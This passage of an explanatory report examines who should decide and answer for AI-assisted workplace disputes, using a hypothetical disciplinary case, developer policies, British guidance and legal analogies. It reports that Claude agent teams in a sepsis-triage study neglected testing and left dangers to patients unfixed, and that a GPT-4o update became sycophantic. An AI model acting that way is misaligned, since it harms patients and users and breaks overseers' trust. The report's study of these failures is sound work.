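| OpenAI | A human must review automated high-stakes actions, including in employment and legal matters | None in its usage policies |
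| Google | A human must supervise automated decisions that materially harm individual rights, including in employment and legal matters | None in its prohibited use policy, but customers may not deceive people by claiming that a human alone wrote the output |

Anthropic considers a person qualified if they have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. David Goodchild, who had never handled a disciplinary case before Robin Ramphal's, might not have qualified. The reviewer remains responsible for whether the decision is accurate and appropriate.

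OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no such description of the reviewer. They cover decisions and other steps that "materially affect" someone's rights or other important interests. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires only supervision, which is weaker than review.

Anthropic's rule covers discipline even when the penalty is small. Ben should therefore get a human review and a notice about AI even for a first written warning, which may be too minor to fall under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. This improves on the rule Anthropic announced in 2025, which applied only to consumer-facing output and not to business-to-business dealings.

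The exceptions remove some of that protection. Anthropic exempts internal drafting, research, summarising and analysis, as long as they aren't the final recommendation, and carrying out a decision a person has already made. If Carla decides to warn Ben and then asks the tool for a letter, neither requirement applies, which seems fair. But a timeline for Carla's own use probably counts as summarising. The tool left Ben's message out of the timeline, which changed the result more than many recommendations would. Under this exception, nobody had to tell him the timeline existed.

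OpenAI also forbids inferring an individual's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Managers could easily break this rule. Carla would risk breaking it if she uploaded a recording of the disciplinary meeting and asked whether Ben sounded guilty or nervous.

If two companies agreed to let Anthropic's model, Claude, arbitrate their dispute without human review, they would breach Anthropic's usage policy even if the law accepted their agreement, because the policy has no exception for consent. Anthropic is stricter about criminal justice, where it forbids customers to use its models to make or suggest decisions. They may not use Claude to recommend whether to release a defendant on bail, for example, even if a judge reviews every recommendation.

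Ben can't easily enforce these policies, since they are terms between the developer and its customers. The developer can warn a customer or cut off its access, but it would struggle to detect that Carla had approved a recommendation after ten seconds. Ben might still be able to use a breach as evidence, because a company that ignored its supplier's requirement for human review would find it harder to argue that it had acted reasonably.

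### What developers tell their models about disputes

Developers write rules for their models as well as for customers. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 (*Claude's new constitution*) and uses it in training. The constitution distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows, such as the vendor and Carla, from everyone else, to whom Claude still owes honesty and consideration. If Carla asks Claude about the failed release, Claude works for her but should still be honest and considerate towards Ben.

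Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of a disagreement. By default, it wants Claude to be balanced and to hold back its own opinions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. This would also be a reasonable rule for Ana and Ben's quarrel, but Anthropic wrote it mainly for moral and political controversies, and it includes no instructions for when one colleague accuses another.

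OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec*, has a rule against sycophancy. The facts in an answer shouldn't change because the user has taken a side, so if Carla adds that Ben seemed evasive, the model's interpretation of the logs should stay the same. The rule is less useful if Carla submits only Ana's complaint, because the model could then agree with Ana without being sycophantic.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, and plans to use a revised version when developing models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This supports leaving decisions with people. But Carla and Ben are both people, so human control alone doesn't tell a model how to treat Ben when Carla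 is in control.

A published rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against more than 100 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, each developer's own model judged whether that developer's models had followed the developer's rules. Anthropic's models passed about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These models are now old, and the test used Anthropic's 2023 constitution, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. *SpecEval* also points out that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's rules.

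Some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. OpenAI had told its models to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. When some models explained how to perform CPR, the AI judges marked the answers as violations, even though the situation required CPR. A rule such as "never take sides" could cause a similar failure if a model refused to tell Carla that the logs contain no record of the tests Ana says she ran.

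### Should the model give its view?

A model that always replied that both engineers have a point would be useless to Carla and unfair to whichever engineer was right. A vague answer can also hide a judgment. If the model lists four facts against Ben and one against Ana, it has influenced Carla without stating a conclusion she could check. A plain statement that Ben told nobody about the change is more useful, because she can look for a message that disproves it.

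The case for withholding a verdict is strongest when the model has heard from only one person. Ana chooses what to tell it, and Ben can't reply. An experienced manager in the same position could phone Ben. The model usually can't, and it may already be biased toward the user, so a confident verdict at that stage is very weak evidence.

Declining to comment may not help, because participants in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues tended to read neutral replies as approval. Ana might take "every conflict has two sides" as polite agreement. Asking her whether she ran the tests, and telling her that the answer could change who was at fault, would probably be better.

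How far a model should go depends on the question as well as on whose accounts it has. If Carla asks what the company's policy requires, the model should tell her. If she asks whether the logs support Ben's account, it should give a clear answer, cite the entries and mention any gaps. If she asks which engineer is lying, it should be much more cautious, even if it has both accounts. It hasn't met either engineer, and under *Ramphal* a manager's human advisers were supposed to leave judgments of credibility to the manager.

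This caution could deprive Carla of good advice, because on some files the model may be better than she is at detecting who is lying. The vendor could reduce this problem by having the tool show her the contradictions in each account without naming a liar. She would still get most of what the model had detected, and she would have to work out for herself what it meant.

### Prompts, drafts and logs as evidence

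A saved chat can show more about a manager's thinking than the drafts in *Ramphal* did, because it contains the manager's questions as well as the answers. If Carla's first prompt was "write a warning letter saying that Ben hid the change", she had apparently decided before she consulted the tool. That helps her if she had already read the logs and met Ben, but otherwise it harms her.

The law firm Howard Kennedy expects British employees to ask for the prompts when they suspect that AI played a part in a decision. It thinks employment tribunals may well order employers to disclose prompts that are likely to reveal the basis of the decision. Ben may not have to wait for a tribunal, because data protection law in Britain and the EU lets him request, with some exceptions, the personal data his employer holds about him, which can include prompts that name him.

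Confidential legal advice is one exception. Legal privilege normally lets a company keep its lawyers' advice from the other side, but only if the advice stays confidential. Suppose a solicitor sends Carla written advice that the case against Ben is weak, and she pastes it into a chatbot for a summary. Howard Kennedy warns that the advice may then lose its protection, so Ben's lawyers might get to read it.

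Public chatbots pose the greatest risk to privileged advice, but a company's private system may not be safe either, because IT administrators who aren't authorised to receive the advice may be able to see it. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Enterprise, administrators may be able to access, share and remove users' content and see logs of their activity. English courts are currently strict about who may see privileged advice, according to Howard Kennedy, and other countries may be more lenient.

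The company controls the record only if the chat took place in an account it controls. If Carla used a personal account at home, her employer may not know the chat exists and could need her help to obtain it. She might have left the company by then.

Deleting chats to avoid embarrassing disclosures can also destroy useful evidence, and some organisations delete them automatically. Howard Kennedy points out that British tribunal claims often take more than 18 months to reach a hearing, and that an employer without the chats may struggle to explain its decision. Carla could lose her best evidence too. If she had written, "I've read the logs and think Ben hid the change, so check my reasoning", that message would have helped prove that the judgment was hers.

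Retention periods can easily be too short. Under the EU's AI Act, deployers will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but a British employer that copied this minimum could lose the logs a year before the hearing. A company can also lose records when it changes supplier. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the two sides have agreed otherwise. A company that switched tools in the spring could find in the autumn that nobody has the prompts from Ben's case.

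Running the case again wouldn't replace the lost chat because the tool might give a different answer, especially if the vendor had updated the model. To show what Carla saw, the company would need the original output, the files she submitted and the version of the tool.

Even a complete chat records only part of what Carla did. She might also have spent an afternoon reading messages in another window, or talked to both engineers in the corridor. If only the chat survives, a careful manager could look as if she had let the tool decide.

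## How should an organisation divide authority and responsibility?

Carla's company could settle most of these questions before it switches the tool on. Lee and colleagues observe that workplaces often install an AI system to save time or coordinate work, and that the employee's role becomes clear only afterwards. They suggest asking beforehand where the system will sit in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its outputs, and what that person will need.

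### Five proposals

The most familiar proposal is to name a human decider for every case. Ben then knows whom to ask before anything goes wrong, and Carla knows she can't leave the hard part to somebody else. But if a company has 500 disputes a year and allows three hours for each, it needs 1,500 hours of managers' time, which may be most of what it hoped to save by buying the tool. If it cuts those hours but still names a manager for each case, managers will take the blame for decisions they didn't have time to make properly.

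Responsibility could instead follow control. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, defends a strict version of this idea based on promise theory, which analyses systems whose parts act independently. Nobody in such a system can make promises on another's behalf, and whoever receives an offer can refuse it, so Burgess places responsibility on whoever accepts. On this view, a company that builds a tool on a language model is responsible for acting on the model's output, and the end user has the final responsibility for using the tool.

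This has the merit of holding responsible someone who could still have stopped the harm. In Ben's case that is Carla, but being free to refuse a recommendation helps little if she can't tell that it is wrong. Burgess warns against looking for a human scapegoat and accepts that negligence elsewhere could shift the blame. But his principle still holds the last person in the chain responsible, and organisations usually make that person the scapegoat.

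Dividing responsibility in proportion to control seems fairer, but it is difficult when two parties could have prevented the same error. Suppose that 4 timelines in every 100 omit a message that matters. The vendor could have prevented three of these omissions by testing better, and the employer could have caught three by giving managers an hour per case. At least two of the four were therefore within both parties' control. Somebody has to decide how to split responsibility for those, and investigating who could have done what may cost more than the dispute is worth.

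According to an old legal maxim, whoever takes the benefit should bear the burden. Carla gains little from the tool, while her employer saves money and the vendor collects a fee, so it would be odd for her to carry most of the risk. But gaining from a tool is different from being at fault, and an employer that tested the tool thoroughly may gain more from it than one that didn't. The maxim is therefore a better guide to who should pay for training, reviewers and appeals than to who is to blame.

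The organisation could also answer for every wrong decision, regardless of fault. Ben wouldn't have to work out whether the vendor, the personnel adviser or Carla had made the mistake, and only the company can change the whole procedure. The law mostly doesn't go this far. It would cost the company more, and Ben might never learn what went wrong, because a company can pay compensation without explaining anything. Carla may also take less care over her decisions if she never has to answer for them.

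The last proposal is to let an AI system make binding decisions on small, reversible matters, with an appeal to a person. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 disputes over $40 each and is wrong in 50, half of them against the employee. If one in five of those 25 employees appeals and wins, the other 20 lose $40 each, or $800 in total. Paying a manager $60 an hour to spend half an hour on each dispute would cost $30,000. That is a strong argument for the tool, provided the same few people don't keep losing. But appeals correct only the mistakes that people notice and bother to challenge.

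A company can adopt most of these proposals at once, because they mostly address different questions. It can compensate Ben without asking who was at fault, require Carla to give him the reasons, and blame people only for what they could have prevented. The main conflict is over money, because naming a decider is worthwhile only if the company pays for the time and access the job requires.

### What a named decider needs

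Helena Almeida, a lawyer at the payroll company ADP Canada, describes managers who go from reviewing AI output to simply approving it because it looks polished and confident. In Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *As AI makes workplace decisions, who's actually accountable?*, she argues that reviewers must understand what the AI is doing, be able to question it, have the authority to override it, and know that they own the decision. Her list is sensible but omits time and access to the evidence, which probably cost an employer the most.

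The organisation should first settle who can override the tool, because Carla isn't the decider if she can't. If only a director can depart from the tool's recommendation, the director should sign the letter and answer to Ben for the decision. Carla can still tell Ben what she did, but she shouldn't have to defend a result she couldn't change.

She also needs the evidence itself. If the company shows her only a timeline, she can be held responsible for how she read it, but whoever restricted her access should be held responsible for what was missing. If there is a good reason for the restriction, such as private medical details in the messages, the company should give the case to someone who is allowed to see them.

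A shortage of time is harder to judge because most managers are busy. If Carla could have moved a meeting and didn't, the fault is partly hers. If employees on a central team get ten minutes per case and lose pay for falling behind, the manager who set that target is more to blame than they are.

Competence depends on the tool as well as the person. A radiologist told Lee and colleagues that he wanted the software to warn him when it might be unreliable because the image quality was poor or the scan was unlike its training data. A physician in the same study had found such tools too opaque to learn from, and started using them only after she had developed her own judgment. A new manager might decide a few cases without the tool before she uses it. If the company assigns her a dismissal case in her first week, whoever assigned it shares responsibility for her mistakes, although she should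 say that she isn't ready to decide it.

Finally, the company mustn't punish Carla for disagreeing with the tool. A worker at a chain told Lee and colleagues that someone visited every week to check whether staff were following the scheduling system. Such pressure can make sense in scheduling because, according to a supply chain analyst in the same study, one person who ignores the system disrupts everyone else's work. That reason hardly applies to disputes, because Carla doesn't disrupt anyone else's case when she departs from the tool in Ben's.

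However, a penalty for disagreeing doesn't always excuse going along with a decision. If Carla expects only an awkward conversation with her director, she should still refuse to sign a warning that she thinks is wrong. If she expects to lose her job, it would be harsh to blame her much, and the director who created the threat deserves more blame. In both cases, the company lacks the independent judgment that it promised Ben.

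### What published guidance requires

Acas is the public body that helps employers and workers in Britain resolve disputes. Under its *Code of Practice on Disciplinary and Grievance Procedures* (2015), different people should investigate misconduct and hold the disciplinary hearing, where practicable. The employee should see the evidence, answer it at a meeting and have a chance to call witnesses. Only a manager with the authority to dismiss should decide on a dismissal, and a manager who has had no part in the case should hear any appeal, wherever possible. Breaking the code isn't unlawful in itself, but a tribunal can raise or reduce compensation by up to 25% if one side unreasonably failed to follow it.

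The 2015 code doesn't mention AI. A manager with the proper authority could hold the meeting, sign a dismissal letter that an AI tool had written the day before, and appear to have followed every step. Acas has started to revise the code and asked in a consultation, *Draft Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures* (2026), whether AI raises issues that the code or its guidance should address. The consultation closed on 23 September, and the law firm HSF Kramer reports that the new code should take effect in 2027. For now, Acas' *Using AI* advises people to check what AI tools produce and to keep sensitive papers, such as documents from a conciliation case, out of public AI tools. It doesn't advise on who should decide a dispute or answer for the result.

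Acas adopted a clearer rule for its own consultation. AI tools may sort the responses by theme, but Acas will not base decisions solely on their analysis, and its staff will review every response. An employer could use a similar rule for complaints, though the word "solely" would still allow a decision based almost entirely on the tool's analysis.

Arbitrators have more detailed guidance from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body for people who resolve disputes. Its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) tells arbitrators not to give up their decision-making powers to AI, to verify its output independently and to take responsibility for every part of an award. Using AI reduces nobody's responsibility unless the arbitrators and the parties agree otherwise in writing. An employer shouldn't copy that exception, because Ben would find it hard to refuse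 such an agreement.

Parts of Ciarb's guideline are difficult to apply. Ciarb advises arbitrators against delegating legal research or the interpretation of facts to AI if this could influence a decision, but research that couldn't influence a decision would be pointless. Ciarb also says arbitrators should not use AI if the parties disagree about it, but only encourages them to consult the parties first, so an arbitrator who doesn't may never hear an objection.

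Ciarb's longer model order is stricter, and its consultation process can be slow. Before arbitrators use AI in a way the order classes as high-risk, the parties get 14 days to comment. If either party asks for a hearing, the arbitrators have another 14 days after it to decide. This could add more than a month to a case, which may be reasonable in a large commercial arbitration but would be far too long for a written warning. An employer could easily copy one of the order's rules, which bars the arbitrators from using the AI if they miss their deadline after the hearing.

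The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's 2024 guide also aims to prevent arbitrators from delegating decisions to AI, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST is more general. It recommends that organisations document roles for overseeing AI and that senior executives take responsibility for decisions about its risks. An organisation could follow both recommendations without deciding who will explain a warning to Ben.

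### Lessons from administrative law

US administrative law offers more help with the limits of delegation. Congress delegates power to agencies that know their fields better than it does but may drift from the purposes it set. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from this for using AI systems to help govern AI. His analysis is preliminary and isn't about workplaces, but much of it applies to them.

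Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially clear when it delegates very important questions. Carla's company should likewise give a tool specific instructions, such as to approve taxi fares of up to $60 for anyone who worked past 10 p.m., rather than tell it to "resolve expense disputes fairly". The company could also give the tool no authority over dismissals or findings of dishonesty.

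Agencies must also give the true reasons for their actions, rather than plausible justifications they thought of later. An employer can't rely on a language model's own explanation to reveal the true reasons for its decision. Caputo hopes that research on how models work, and monitoring of their written reasoning, could eventually give better assurance that the stated reasons are the real ones than anyone gets from human officials. Until then, the employer can make the tool record the rule and the evidence it relied on before the decision goes out, so that a person can at least check whether they support the result.

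A court that can't judge a technical decision can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave reasons. Similarly, a director hearing Ben's appeal may be unable to tell whether he meant to hide his change, but she can check whether the decider read his messages. She can't do this with only the timeline, because it omitted one of them.

Agencies usually have to consult the public before they make new rules, partly because the people affected know things that officials don't. Acas similarly tells employers to involve staff when they develop disciplinary rules. Ana and Ben's colleagues, for example, might point out that engineers on night duty have to make late changes, so a strict ban on late changes wouldn't work.

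The director should examine the tool's decisions more closely than a court examines an agency's. Congress and the courts often defer to an agency because it knows more than they do, but Carla may know far more about her team than the tool does. Her company would be using the tool mainly to save time, which is a much weaker reason for deference.

### Does naming a responsible person improve care?

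There is some evidence that holding people accountable reduces their errors when they work with automated systems. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The best recent evidence on making one member of a team responsible comes from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

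*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

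The teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two. Mythos Preview agents in teams tested the finished program less often than those working alone, and when they found a danger to patients, they were less likely to try to fix it.

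Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did adding reviewers or requiring programmers to report concerns to the project manager. Making one programmer the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked on three of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written statement of the system's safety requirements. In an analysis across models, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team with the lead alone, 15 with the statement alone and 32 with both.

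About three-quarters of the lead's effect disappeared once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether the agents had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This suggests the lead helped mainly because somebody now did those jobs. The programmers who were all told they were responsible had also been told to fix faults anywhere, so it probably mattered that only the lead had the job.

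In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller, at 3 to 17 points. The combination again did best, although for one model it closed only part of the gap. The link between neglected checks and unsafe results was also weaker, and was consistent for only one of the five models.

The study used only Claude models, which can't lose their jobs or resent a colleague, so it is indirect evidence about managers. Its safety score also rewarded caution, and catching more sepsis cases usually meant treating more healthy people. In a disciplinary case, it isn't obvious which mistake a cautious decision-maker should try to avoid. The safety lead had real power as well as a title, so its success isn't evidence that printing Carla's name on a letter makes her more careful. The teams did not reliably improve when the project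 manager was responsible for handling safety concerns but could only read the files. This fits the idea that whoever is responsible needs the power to act, although the arrangement also relied on programmers to report problems they might never have looked for.

### Ana and Ben's case, step by step

The table applies these ideas to a possible written warning. It assumes that the company has no strong evidence that the tool judges better than its managers. A personnel adviser investigates, Carla decides and a director hears any appeal.

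| Step | What the AI may do | Who decides | Who answers to Ana and Ben | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking complaints | Summarise each account for its author to correct | The adviser, on whether to open a case | The adviser | Both original accounts and the corrected summaries |
| Finding facts | Build a timeline with links to the evidence; list gaps and contradictions | The adviser, on what to investigate | The adviser | The messages and logs, the tool's output, and what the adviser checked |
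| Weighing the facts | Recommend a finding after Carla has written down her own | Carla | Carla | Her dated note, the recommendation, and why she changed her mind, if she did |
| Choosing the sanction | List the relevant rules and the penalties in similar cases | Carla | Carla | The cases she compared and her reason for the penalty |
| Giving reasons | Correct the language of a letter that Carla drafted | Carla | Carla, in writing and in person | Her draft, the final letter and a notice about the use of AI |
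| Hearing the appeal | Find the evidence relevant to each ground of appeal | The director | The director | The grounds, any new evidence and the reasons for the result |

The adviser gives Carla the evidence without a view on which engineer is lying, and Ana and Ben see the same evidence before the meeting. If Carla ordered the rushed release herself, another manager should take her place.

The company also needs someone to answer for the tool across all cases. The head of personnel could do this, since she can change the tool, the time limits and the rules. The chain worker in Lee and colleagues' study wanted to know why the scheduling system kept giving one colleague the same station, and an explanation of a single shift wouldn't have told him. Similarly, Ben may suspect that the tool recommends warnings more often for engineers who write in a second language. Carla can't check this from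 one file, but the head of personnel can compare hundreds of files.

This arrangement takes up several people's time. A firm with ten employees may not have enough uninvolved managers for it, and under the code, tribunals take an employer's size and resources into account. Acas estimates that formal disciplinary and grievance procedures cost British employers £2.36 billion a year, and that informal resolution costs a tenth as much. If Ana and Ben can agree on how to handle future releases, the company may not need a decider.

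### What changes with the stakes

Suppose Ben could lose his job, and that Carla may issue warnings but only a director may dismiss someone. Now suppose instead that the dispute is over a $40 taxi fare. Ben took the taxi home after the release, and Ana, who manages the team's travel budget, refused to refund him because he hadn't asked her beforehand. The company has tested the tool on old expense claims and given it authority over small claims.

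| Step | Possible dismissal | Disputed $40 taxi fare |
|---|---|---|
| Taking complaints | No change | The tool takes both accounts and asks for the receipt; nobody opens a formal case |
| Finding facts | The adviser must read the full message thread instead of relying on the timeline | The tool checks the receipt, Ben's working hours and the travel policy |
| Weighing the facts | The director decides and answers; the tool may list overlooked evidence but not recommend a finding | The tool decides under a written rule; a finance manager answers |
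| Choosing the sanction | The director decides and answers, and records why a final warning wouldn't be enough | There is no sanction; the tool approves the refund or refuses it |
| Giving reasons | The director writes the letter and meets Ben | The tool sends both engineers the rule, the evidence it used and the finance manager's name |
| Hearing the appeal | The chief executive or an outsider decides and answers, because the director has already judged the case | The finance manager hears both engineers and can reverse the result within a week |

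The possible dismissal mainly changes who decides. The tool can still organise evidence, but it no longer has a role in judging guilt, which is consistent with Rhodes and Hornsey's view that British law requires people to decide misconduct dismissals. In the taxi dispute, nearly every cell in the table changes, because a mistake costs little and the finance manager can reverse it by paying Ben $40.

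The sum alone isn't a sufficient test, though. Robin Ramphal's two mistaken purchases totalled £37.03, but he lost his job because his employer came to doubt his honesty. If the tool suspects that Ben altered his receipt, it should make no finding and pass the case to the adviser, because the dispute is now about Ben's honesty rather than the $40.
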